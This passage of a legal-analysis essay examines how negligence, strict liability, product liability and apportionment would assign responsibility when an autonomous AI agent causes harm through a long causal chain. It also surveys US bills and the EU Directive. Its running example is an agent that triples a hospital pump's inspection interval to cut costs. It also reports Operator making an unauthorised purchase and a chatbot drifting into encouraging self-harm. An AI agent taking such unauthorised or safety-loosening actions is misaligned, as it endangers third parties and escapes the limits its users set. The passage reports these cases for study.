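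| Narrow | An agent changes 6 months to 18, a second company's software copies the number, a technician notices it and approves it, and a pump fails 14 months after the edit | No | No |

The patient's lawyer would use the broad description and the developer's lawyer the narrow one. Clarence Morris, a twentieth-century American torts scholar, thought most disputed cases were like this. According to *Foreseeability Conventions*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, he accepted that some accidents are so typical that any jury would find them foreseeable, and others so freakish that none would. For everything in between, the answer depends on how much detail the court includes, and Morris found "no authoritative guide to the proper way to describe facts".

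The article illustrates the problem with a flood. In January 1959 a badly moored cargo ship broke loose on the Buffalo River and knocked a second ship free. Both then hit a drawbridge that nobody had raised, because its operator had left early for a tavern. The wreck dammed the river, and water and ice flooded property for three miles upstream. Anyone could have predicted that a loose ship would damage property along the river, though not through that sequence of events. Judge Henry Friendly preferred the broader description of the harm, and the flooded owners won.

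Describing an injury in more detail favours the defendant, because each added detail rules out some of the ways the injury could have happened and so lowers its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's bad edit could lead to an injury by 500 different routes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. A developer asked about any one route can truthfully say that it was very unlikely. But the chance of an injury by at least one route is about 5 percent, which is high enough to take precautions against.

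The risk standard, which limits liability to the risks that made the conduct careless, has the same problem, because a court still has to describe those risks. On the older view, a person is simply negligent, which Hurd and Moore (2002) write as Nx in *Negligence in the Air*. Under the risk standard, a person x is negligent toward a victim y with respect to a harm z, written Nxyz, so a court cannot apply the standard until it has decided what z is. In the pump case, z could be "injury to a patient" or "injury from a part that wore out after another company had copied the interval".

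Hurd and Moore also object that no single risk makes conduct careless. They hold that an act is careless when its risks together outweigh the reasons for it. Tripling the inspection interval endangered patients and also risked damaging the pumps and interrupting treatment. On their account, it makes no sense to ask which of these risks made the edit careless. The objection matters less in this case than in some others, because anyone would rank injury to patients as the most serious risk.

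### Abungu's argument from design choices

A developer that wants the harm described narrowly can argue that its model is opaque, so nobody can trace why it acts as it does, and that it acts on its own, so nobody can list in advance what it will do. Many scholars agree that these two features make harm from AI hard to foresee, and some conclude that negligence law cannot handle such harm.

Abungu replies that developers chose both features, drawing on an idea from Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar. Engineers routinely define a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, and ignore everything else. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, considers how water and beans become coffee, but treats where the beans come from as somebody else's concern. Each of these "abstraction choices" also determines, usually without anyone saying so, what the designer will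 take responsibility for.

According to Abungu, developers of AI agents make two such choices. First, they choose transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, over systems that people can follow, such as decision trees or written rules, because transformers are more accurate and can do more. Second, they use reinforcement learning, in which the developer specifies a reward and lets the model find its own ways of earning it, and so gives up the ability to specify what the model will do in every situation. Abungu concludes that a company that gave up predictability for better performance should not be able to use the unpredictability as a defence. American courts already apply similar reasoning to evidence, sometimes moving the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct made the facts hard to establish.

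One of the three counterarguments Abungu answers is that developers now spend a lot of money on understanding their models. Abungu replies that they do so after the fact and still put performance first. Another is that the whole industry builds models this way, but American courts have long held that an industry's custom can be careless.

The remaining counterargument is that opacity comes from the technology itself. Abungu concedes that this is persuasive but maintains that developers could reduce opacity by paying more attention to known risks when designing their systems. That reply is the weakest step in the argument. Nobody knows how to write a decision tree that could do the maintenance firm's office work, so the developer had to choose between an opaque agent and no agent. One could still object that the developer chose to profit from a product it could not predict, but that objection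 applies equally to a developer that took every reasonable precaution, so it supports strict liability at least as well as it supports a change to negligence law.

### Three changes to the duty of care

The proposal covers personal injury claims against developers, but only when the agent plans and carries out several steps by itself. The pump case qualifies because the maintenance firm set a goal and the agent decided how to reach it. The proposal has three parts.

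Under the first, courts would keep the rules that already favour injured people. American juries can find a defendant careless even if no one could have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally careless because they created the same risk. Some states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, have also stopped using foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists. The third Restatement recommends this approach, and Steenson (2023) explains that it moves foreseeability to the question of breach.

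The second part would change the law in most states, which still decide duty by foreseeability. Judges decide whether there was a duty, so a claim that fails on this point never reaches a jury. New York judges look closely at the facts of each case. Abungu would have them decide by category instead, treating as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent. An agent is misaligned when it pursues something that people did not intend. Courts in states such as Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let public policy override it. Abungu would allow this only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security.

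Abungu illustrates the change with a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. Under a fact-heavy approach, the developer could argue that the mistake came from an unusual interaction between its software and the hospital's data, and a judge might dismiss the claim. Under the category, the judge would ask only whether the agent had gone wrong in one of the three ways and whether somebody was hurt.

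The pump patient would benefit in the same way. The agent was clearly misaligned, because it cut costs as instructed but by a means that nobody wanted. The developer would therefore owe a duty even if it knew nothing about infusion pumps. The UK taskforce expects many claims against makers of general-purpose models to fail for lack of a duty, so the change would matter a great deal if English judges adopted it.

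Under the third part, juries would still decide breach and proximate cause case by case. The developer could show that it had designed and tested the agent carefully, or that the injury was not a foreseeable result of its conduct.

### Why long chains remain a problem

The third part keeps a defence that is especially useful to developers when the causal chain is long. Abungu lists three reasons why a plaintiff may lose on proximate cause: the type of injury was unforeseeable, the injury came about through an unexpected chain of events, or the victim was outside the area of foreseeable danger. The pump patient should have little difficulty with the first and third. But the developer could argue that the chain of events was unexpected, and could describe that chain in as much detail as it liked. Abungu first worries that developers will escape liability by calling the causal pathway "novel,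 complex, or obscure", but the proposal prevents this only at the duty stage.

The developer could also cite *Paroline v. United States* (2014), excerpted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*. In that case, the US Supreme Court wrote that proximate cause rules out liability when the link between conduct and result is so weak that the result is better described as "mere fortuity".

Abungu gives two reasons for not extending the proposal to proximate cause. Broad categories suit questions of law, which judges decide, and juries seem to treat both sides fairly on proximate cause. In Abungu's words, "The problem lies at the gate, not beyond it." This reasoning is convincing for the hospital example, in which the agent's mistake leads almost directly to the death, but less convincing for the pump case, in which another company's software, a technician and 14 months come between the edit and the injury.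 Abungu accepts that the argument from design choices has implications for proximate cause too. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose proposals go further, would have judges read foreseeability broadly at the proximate cause stage as well.

The defence may be weaker than it sounds. In two old cases that Abungu cites in connection with it, the courts found the injury foreseeable. In one, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it crashed again and injured a passenger. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The Buffalo flood involved at least three careless parties, and the ship's owner still had to pay. However, those accidents took much less than 14 months to play out, and unlike the technician, nobody involved looked at the danger and approved it.

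Under the proposal, the pump patient would get a hearing against the developer but might not win. The hearing would still be useful, because American plaintiffs whose claims survive an early motion to dismiss can generally demand documents from the other side, and the patient badly needs the developer's logs and test results.

### Rane's paradox and presumptions

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, reaches a similar view of developers by considering who can predict what an AI system will do. People are fairly good at predicting each other because they have similar bodies, upbringings and habits of thought. They tend to apply the same instincts to machines that talk like people, and are misled. Rane mentions an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, the background in most of its wolf pictures. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who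 was crossing away from a crosswalk, because the system had no concept of jaywalking. A human driver would not make that mistake, so a pedestrian has no reason to expect it.

Developers are better placed to foresee harm, since they can run their systems thousands of times and see what goes wrong. But testing costs money and may produce embarrassing results, so a company racing its competitors has little incentive to do it.

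Rane proposes four presumptions, two for regulators and two for courts. Regulators should presume that people will credit AI systems with human-like understanding, and should make developers account for this in their safety tests. They should also presume that developers will not test thoroughly or share the results without an incentive, such as a legal requirement or a reward. Courts should presume that AI systems behave differently from people and are harder to predict. They should also presume that nobody should use AI where its decisions could do people serious harm. Developers and users of AI could rebut the courts' presumptions with evidence about the particular system.

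Rane describes four things that would help a developer do this:

- a published analysis of how the model behaves, including how it is likely to fail
- results from independent testers who tried it on a representative sample of its real uses
- data and code that let others check those results, in confidence if necessary
- a new review whenever somebody wants to use the model for a purpose it was not tested for

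In the pump case, the developer would need tests showing how often its agents changed safety settings while doing unattended office work, and it might have them. Rane's claim that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish such tests is out of date, because all three companies now publish safety test results with their major models. But those results are unlikely to cover maintenance schedules. The developer would say that the maintenance firm chose this use and should have arranged the new review. Rane places the burden on "those creating and using AI models" and doesn't say how to divide it between them.

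The presumptions also help little with the later part of the chain, because they concern what the agent did. Ordinary software did the copying, and the approval was an ordinary human mistake. The technician did not need to know anything about AI to see that 18 months was a strange interval for a hospital pump. This weakens the defence that nobody can be expected to foresee how an AI agent will go wrong, even though Rane would agree with that general claim.

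### Whether broad categories limit anything

If courts may describe harms as broadly as they like, foreseeability might no longer protect any defendant. A description such as "somebody gets hurt" covers every accident. Hurd and Moore note that every human action is foreseen under some description, so a court can always say that a defendant foresaw something.

*Foreseeability Conventions* responds that judges have settled over time on the level of detail that suits each type of case, so courts do not choose their descriptions freely. In contract cases, they look for a specific loss that both sides had in mind when they made the deal, because the parties could have bargained over it. In negligence cases, they require only a general kind of harm. Criminal courts are stricter because the penalties are harsher. After an explosion killed six workers at a chewing gum factory whose owners knew about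 the dangerous dust, New York's highest court threw out the criminal charges because nobody could have foreseen how that particular explosion started. According to the article, the owners would have faced substantial liability in a civil case.

Some of these conventions settle the matter without any inquiry into the facts. If a careless driver injures someone and a doctor's bad treatment makes the injury worse, American courts generally treat the doctor's mistake as foreseeable. Abungu's category would be a similar rule, and no more arbitrary. The medical rule also has a limit that could matter for long chains. If the bad treatment leads to a second round of bad treatment, some legal authority supports releasing the driver from liability for the harm that follows. A court that applied the same rule to AI agents might hold the developer liable for the second company's copying but not for the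 technician's approval.

A broad category of harm at the duty stage also leaves other limits on liability in place. The visitor who tripped over the hospital's relocated test bench suffered a personal injury traceable to a misaligned agent, so Abungu's category would probably cover it. The claim should still fail at the proximate cause stage, under the risk standard. This is a good reason to keep proximate cause as a limit, even though it is also the basis of the developer's best argument against the pump patient.

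Courts could reject the visitor's claim and still allow the patient's by requiring the kind of injury to be foreseeable, but not how it happened. Friendly did roughly this in the flood case, when he declined to ask whether the damage had come about in a foreseeable way. American courts disagree on whether this is required, so judges in some states could take this approach without changing the law.

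There is also a practical reason to ignore the route. A developer can reduce the risk from all 500 routes at once by training its agents to leave safety settings alone, or by making them ask a person first. A sensible description of the harm is therefore about as broad as the precaution that would have prevented it. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues argue in *AI Agents & Liability* that existing technical research can help by identifying categories of foreseeable harm and the reasonable steps developers can take to reduce them.

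The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating doubt that such liability would make anyone more careful, since people cannot take precautions against harms they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that courts would still consider foreseeability at the later stages, that compensating victims is a worthwhile aim in itself, and that developers might respond with general precautions such as more transparent models.

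### Whether testing adds to liability

A developer that tests its agents will find out how they fail, and what a defendant knew can count against it in court. Suppose the developer ran 10,000 office tasks before releasing its model and found that the agent loosened a safety setting in 20 of them. The patient's lawyer would show the jury those results, but would have no such evidence against a rival that never ran the test. Knowledge can also help create a duty. Rane discusses *Tarasoff* (1976), in which a psychiatric patient threatened to kill a particular person and later did so. The California court held that the psychiatric staff had a duty to prevent it, partly because the harm was so foreseeable. If liability grows with foresight, developers may decide that it is safer not to test their agents.

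The usual answer is that a court also considers what the defendant should have known, so ignorance is no defence if a reasonable developer would have run the test. Abungu's category strengthens this answer, because the developer would owe a duty whatever it knew. Testing would then matter mainly to whether the developer breached that duty, and there it usually helps the defendant. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* notes that under current American law, a company that carries out all the standard evaluations and red-teaming (attacking its own model to find weaknesses) is unlikely to be liable if somebody later gets round its safeguards. A developer that did no testing could say only that the agent's behaviour was a surprise, and Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence that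 its safeguards were inadequate.

Rane's presumptions would reverse the incentive more directly, since a developer with no test results would have nothing to rebut them with. Rane also suggests that, in low-risk or extraordinary cases, regulators could offer safe harbours to developers that are unusually open about dangerous behaviour. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions.

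These replies work less well when a fault is rare and nobody knows how to remove it than when a developer can find and fix it. A developer that releases the model anyway, with 20 failures in 10,000 on record, may have decided reasonably, but it will look worse to a jury than a competitor that never counted its failures. Publishing the figure would help the developer because, as Rane points out, a warning makes the harm more foreseeable to other people and so moves some of the responsibility to them. In the pump case, it would move to the maintenance firm, which could have read the warning and restricted what its agent could edit. The patient could not have acted on the warning, and would be worse off if the firm could not afford to pay.

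## The view that liability should not depend on foresight

Even under Abungu's proposal, the pump patient would have to convince a jury that the developer had been careless. A developer that had tested its agents well and trained them to respect safety settings could win even though one of them set off the events that led to the injury. Supporters of strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, think the developer should pay in that case too.

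Proponents of this view start from the premise that even careful companies will build agents that do damage. Haykel (2025) gives a small example in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. OpenAI designed its experimental agent Operator to ask before taking any step it could not undo, such as a payment, but in February 2025 Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. If reasonable care cannot remove such risks, negligence may be the wrong framework for them. Hawthorne urges AI companies and their customers to consider this possibility in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*.

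### The harm that remains after reasonable care

Courts often treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent on average, a test that the American judge Learned Hand put into a formula in 1947. To illustrate what this test leaves out, suppose a developer supplies agents to 1,000 firms, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $1 million injury, for an expected harm of $1,000 per agent per year. Making the agent ask permission before it changes a safety setting would cost $200 a year and lower the expected harm to $400. Having a person review every edit would cost another $500 and lower it to $100.

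The permission check is worth buying because it prevents $600 of harm for $200, but the full review would cost $500 and prevent only $300 of harm. A developer that buys only the check has taken reasonable care, and $400 of expected harm remains.

| Per agent, per year | Negligence | Strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's spending on care | $200 | $200 |
| Harm the developer pays for | $0 | $400 |
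| Harm the victims bear | $400 | $0 |
| Developer's profit if the agent earns $2,000 | $1,800 | $1,400 |
| Developer's profit if the agent earns $500 | $300 | A loss of $100 |

The developer buys the same precautions under both rules, but strict liability changes how many agents it supplies. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 agents each earn only $500 a year but cost $600 in precautions and injuries. The developer keeps supplying them under negligence because other people bear most of that cost, but withdraws them under strict liability. Herbosch describes this weakness of negligence.

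The two rules also give the developer different incentives to do research. Suppose research costing $100,000 a year could halve the remaining harm, from $400 to $200 per agent. Under strict liability, this would save the developer $140,000 a year on the 700 more valuable agents, and the other 300 would become profitable again. Under negligence, the developer would save nothing unless a court was likely to find it careless for not doing the research. Such carelessness is hard to prove because, as Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the injured person has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and declining to build or release the system does not count as one.

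These figures assume that every victim sues and wins. If only half did, the developer would pay $200 rather than $400 for the remaining harm and would make a $100 profit even on the $500 agents. It would withdraw them only if more than three quarters of victims succeeded. Weil expects many AI harms to be traceable to a particular system, unlike the damage from greenhouse gases. But the pump patient may never learn that an agent was involved, and the developer's incentive weakens with each victim who does not find out.

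### Weil's proposals

American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Anyone who does either must pay for the resulting injuries, however careful they were. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Weil thinks courts could treat training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties as abnormally dangerous, or state legislatures could tell them to.

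This would still require the general danger to be foreseeable, but the developer could no longer escape liability by showing that it could not have prevented the particular accident.

The pump case fits the category badly. The developer's activity is uncommon enough, since few companies train advanced models, but an office agent that edits maintenance files seems much less dangerous than dynamite. The phrase about everyone taking care is also an obstacle, because if the technician had been careful, an inspector would have found the worn part and nobody would have been hurt. The patient would have to argue that the relevant activity is the release of the model for all its uses, some of which are much more dangerous than scheduling inspections.

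Weil reads foreseeability broadly at the proximate cause stage, so it would be enough to foresee that a misaligned agent might hurt somebody by changing a setting it should have left alone. The developer could not defeat the claim by pointing out that nobody expected the copying or the approval.

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for any company to pay for, and that the threat of a lawsuit afterwards does little to discourage them. A bankrupt developer pays the same whether it caused $100 billion or $1 trillion of damage, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Weil would therefore have courts collect some of the money before a disaster happens, through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

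Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a kind of failure usually does $10 million of damage, but does $100 billion once for every 1,000 of these smaller cases. The developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion, so the disaster would leave $90 billion unpaid. Spread over the 1,000 smaller cases, that comes to $90 million each. A developer sued over one of the smaller failures would pay $10 million in compensation and $90 million in punitive damages, and would then have a reason to prevent the disaster as well.

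The extra damages would apply only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the small harm would also make the large one less likely. Without that condition, developers might spend money preventing embarrassing minor failures and neglect the serious danger. In the pump case, the best prevention would be to train agents not to override safety settings in pursuit of a goal. That training might also make agents safer when they control something far more dangerous than a maintenance schedule, so a court could increase the patient's award. The size of the increase would be very difficult to estimate because nobody has good figures for the chance of the disaster.

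Weil concedes that this is a lot to ask of judges. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Courts also cannot announce their policy before a case arrives, whereas a legislature could warn developers in advance by passing a statute. Weil also accepts that the scheme would do little about disasters that are not preceded by smaller failures.

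### Product liability and the meaning of a defect

Most strict liability for injuries from things that companies sell is product liability. The injured person has to show that the product had a defect, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked part. A design defect affects every copy. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. Liability is strict mainly for manufacturing defects. Many states find a design defective only if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to asking whether the designer was careless. The edit to the pump schedule came from the way the model normally worked, so the patient would probably have to prove a design defect. The claim could fail even before that, because American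 courts have usually treated standalone software as a service, to which product liability does not apply, as Haykel notes.

The European Union settled that point in its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985. The products it covers include standalone software, software that customers use over the internet and AI systems, according to a chart in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024). Free and open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and a company that supplies a defective component, which could be a model inside another company's agent, can also be liable.

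Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or less safe than the law requires. Judges look at the product rather than at what its maker knew. They consider the product's foreseeable uses, how it may affect products connected to it, and whether it can keep learning after release.

The pump patient could argue that nobody expects an agent to save money by tripling the inspection interval for hospital equipment. The developer could reply that no agent is perfect and that this one made fewer mistakes than a human clerk. The patient could then cite a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that courts may treat every pacemaker of a model with an abnormal risk of failure as defective, without proof that the particular device was faulty. By the same reasoning, tests showing that the agent loosened safety settings unusually often might be enough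 to treat it as defective. But a judge would still have to decide how often is too often, which may be no easier than deciding whether the developer was careless.

The patient must also prove the damage and the causal link, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways:

- a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses
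- it must presume the causal link if the product was defective and the injury is of a kind typical of that defect
- it must presume the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that they are likely

Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. The disclosure rule applies only once there is a defendant to sue, so it would help the patient get the developer's test results but not find out which companies had handled the schedule.

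Foresight still matters in one defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence should fail in the pump case because this kind of failure was already well known, even if the developer did not know about it. It could succeed for a wholly new kind of failure.

Governments can exclude this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 rules. Otherwise national laws should differ little, because the Directive generally bars member states from adopting stricter or weaker rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). No court has therefore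 decided a case under them yet. An agent that reached the market earlier generally stays under the old rules, even if the harm appears years later.

### Causation and remoteness under strict liability

Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove that the agent's edit caused the injury. Without some limit on remoteness, a developer would be liable for every injury that would not have happened without its software, including that of the visitor who tripped over the hospital's relocated test bench.

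Courts have long applied such limits to dangerous activities. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), vibration from blasting frightened mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court held that strict liability did not cover the loss. Blasting is abnormally dangerous because it throws debris and shakes buildings, but the young mink died because mink are nervous animals. The court's reasoning is much like the risk standard, except that the court considered the risks that made the activity dangerous instead of those that made the defendant careless.

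The House of Lords set a stricter limit in *Cambridge Water Co v Eastern Counties Leather plc* (1994). Solvent spilled at a tannery had soaked into the ground and, over years, reached a borehole more than a mile away. English law imposes a form of strict liability on people who keep dangerous things that escape from their land, even if they were not careless. The Lords held that the tannery still did not have to pay, because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen that kind of damage.

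The case of the patient harmed by the pump should pass both tests. An uninspected pump is dangerous because it may hurt a patient, and that danger was foreseeable even if the chain of events that led to the harm was not.

The technician's approval would matter less than it does in negligence. Under section 522 of the second Restatement, a person who carries out an abnormally dangerous activity is liable even if another person's unexpected carelessness or recklessness caused the harm. Under a comparable rule for products in the EU Directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. However, the Directive leaves most questions of causation to national law, so the developer could still argue that the technician's decision was the only legal cause. That would be hard to argue, because the technician only failed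 to stop a danger that the agent had created.

### Proposals in the United States

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new rules for AI. But legal experts cited in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) say few precedents establish who pays when an agent does damage. Members of Congress have made several proposals to settle the question, but none had become law by early December 2026.

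The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people bring federal claims against the developers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that if the developer is insolvent or beyond a court's reach, the deployer may be liable in its place. The deployer could then seek repayment from the developer. If the model in the pump case came from a foreign company with no American assets, the patient could claim against the maintenance firm instead, but the firm would have to seek repayment from that same company.

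The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 2 December 2026. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Rewriting a shared file was unintended, but a developer would dispute that it was an action against a patient whom the file did not mention. The final wording could decide whether developers are liable for harms at the end of a long causal chain or only for direct ones, such as an agent breaking into somebody's computer.

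Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft from October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their agents, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). A narrower bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, still relies mainly on foresight. Its main rule is a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

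State legislators can also choose between two model bills that the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI-safety non-profit, published in July. The first imposes strict liability on developers of the most advanced AI models, but only for catastrophic harm, so the pump patient could not use it. Even this bill relies on foresight when a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. The developer is then liable for later uses only if the harm was "reasonably foreseeable", according to the institute's summary. The second bill would suit the patient better because it applies ordinary product liability to these models. The institute explains that this bill treats the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

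Other bills would reduce liability. Illinois Senate bill *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish safety and transparency reports. The federal RISE Act would also protect developers from lawsuits in exchange for disclosure, but only for AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*).

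### Insurance and innovation

One objection to strict liability is that it could ruin a developer that did nothing wrong. A large company could easily pay for one pump injury, but thousands of customers may use the same model, and it may make the same mistake for many of them at once.

The usual answer is insurance. Weil would require developers to carry more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. The insurer would act as what Weil calls "a more cautious decision maker", because a developer could not release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the developer could afford. If no insurer would cover it, that would be a reason to think the model is too dangerous to release.

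Delayed harm is harder to insure. An insurer that covers car accidents learns within a year or two whether it charged enough. Insurers of asbestos companies received claims decades after selling the policies, and their prices had not allowed for so many. Liability policies now often cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the developer let such a policy lapse before the pump failed, it might have no cover for an edit its agent made fourteen months earlier. A legal duty to insure would therefore have to continue for years after a developer withdrew a model.

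Another solution is to limit what developers owe. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, but federal law caps their total liability. A cap makes insurance easier to find, but it removes the incentive to prevent harm above the cap, which Weil considers the most important to prevent. Haykel also considers no-fault funds, which pay victims regardless of who was to blame. A fund would be much quicker for the pump patient than a lawsuit against the developer. But if every developer paid in at the same rate, none would save money by making safer agents.

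Strict liability may also discourage useful products. In the example above, withdrawing the $500 agents was right because each cost $600 in precautions and injuries. Suppose each also did $300 of good to people who never paid for it, for instance by shortening hospital waiting lists. Each agent would be worth $800 to society, but the developer would still withdraw it. Weil replies that AI companies currently have the opposite incentive, because they keep their earnings while strangers bear much of the risk. Which effect is larger probably varies by use, and this variation supports stricter rules for dangerous uses than for safe ones.

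Some scholars would give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung expect it to serve mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that liability directly addresses the underlying problem that developers impose risks on other people.

### Paying for other people's carelessness

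In the pump case, parties other than the developer decided to let the agent edit a safety file unsupervised, wrote the software that copied the new interval, and employed the technician. Making the developer pay for the whole injury seems unfair if those parties were careless and the developer was not.

The developer might recover some of the money from the other companies afterwards, and could charge its customers more to cover the rest. The patient would at least not have to wait while the companies argued. But the developer would bear the loss if the maintenance firm was insolvent, and careful customers would pay the higher prices along with careless ones unless the developer could tell them apart.

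A firm that expects the developer to pay also has less reason to check its agent's work. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill exempts deployers from its new rule but leaves negligence law in place, so a victim could presumably still sue a careless deployer. That gives deployers some incentive to be careful, but a patient with an easy claim against a rich developer may not bother with a harder one against a small maintenance firm. The maintenance firm's incentive matters because it could easily have prevented the injury by giving its agent read-only access to the shared file.

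## The view that responsibility should be divided by control over the chain

A court can divide liability for a single harm among several parties, usually in percentages, which lawyers call apportionment. Some scholars would make this the main answer to long causal chains. They think no single party should bear the whole harm, and each should pay according to what it controlled or contributed. In the pump case, the maintenance firm would pay for letting its agent change a safety setting, the second company for software that accepted the change, and the technician's employer for the approval. The developer would pay a share only if it had left out a control it should have built in.

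The hard part is setting each party's share of responsibility, and Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, doubts that foreseeability can settle it. Everyone can foresee that AI agents will sometimes go wrong. That is a reason to say that developers owe a duty of care, but a court cannot use it to split the blame between a developer and a customer who gave a careless instruction. Yao would look instead at who planned the harmful step and whether anyone had authorised it.

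### Who planned the harmful step

Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who distinguished acting together from merely acting side by side. In Bratman's account, people who act together all intend the joint activity, their plans for their own parts fit together, they respond to each other, they keep at it as long as the others do, and they all know this about one another. Yao does not think that an AI agent can share a plan in this sense, but an agent that adjusts to feedback and breaks a goal into steps looks enough like a partner that people supervise it less. Yao therefore uses Bratman's conditions to find where the apparent partnership failed, and matches each kind of failure to rules that courts already apply to people who work together.

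| Type of interaction | Example | Matching doctrine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure tool use: a person controls every step | A search engine query | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings |
| Collaboration: the agent chooses how to reach a person's goal | "Book me a flight" | The control test for independent contractors |
| Collaboration: a person carries out the AI's advice | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
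| Autonomous drift: the agent replaces the person's goal | A companion chatbot starts encouraging self-harm, unprompted | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability |

A client who hires an independent contractor chooses the result but not the method, and if the contractor's methods are careless, the contractor is generally liable and the client is not. Since nobody can sue an AI agent, Yao assigns the liability a contractor would bear to the developer or deployer that gave the agent its powers without limiting them.

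When a professional relies on an expert, the professional has to question the advice, but the expert is responsible for it if they hid how uncertain it was. Under the employment law doctrine of "frolic and detour", an employer is liable for a delivery driver's accident on a small detour, but not on a frolic, which is a substantial trip for the driver's own purposes. Yao treats an agent that has dropped its user's goal as being on a frolic, so the user is not liable and the developer is strictly liable for the design.

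To sort a case, a court would read the interaction log, a timestamped record of what the user typed, what the agent produced, which tools it used and what changed as a result. The court would classify the harmful step itself, not the whole incident, by asking four questions:

- Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
- Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
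- Did the step fall within the agent's declared abilities and its permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without asking, for example by doing something irreversible or something that affected third parties?

In the pump case, the firm told the agent to cut costs, fewer inspections cost less, and the agent evidently had permission to write to the shared file. The agent also affected third parties without asking anyone. Under Yao's test, this is a bad means to an authorised goal rather than a frolic, so the control test applies. As the client that named a result and left the method open, the maintenance firm has some excuse. But if it also set the agent's permissions, it is also the deployer that gave the agent write access with no check on it, and is directly responsible under the control test. The developer would share the blame if it had sold an agent whose access customers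 could not restrict.

It may be too easy to answer yes to the second question. Almost anything that saves money, even cancelling the firm's fire insurance, has some connection to an order to cut costs. If courts read the question that broadly, a customer who gives a vague order will rarely be able to argue that the agent was on a frolic. This seems fair to the patient, since the firm could have given a narrower order, but autonomous drift would then cover few business cases.

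### The Davos sponsorship

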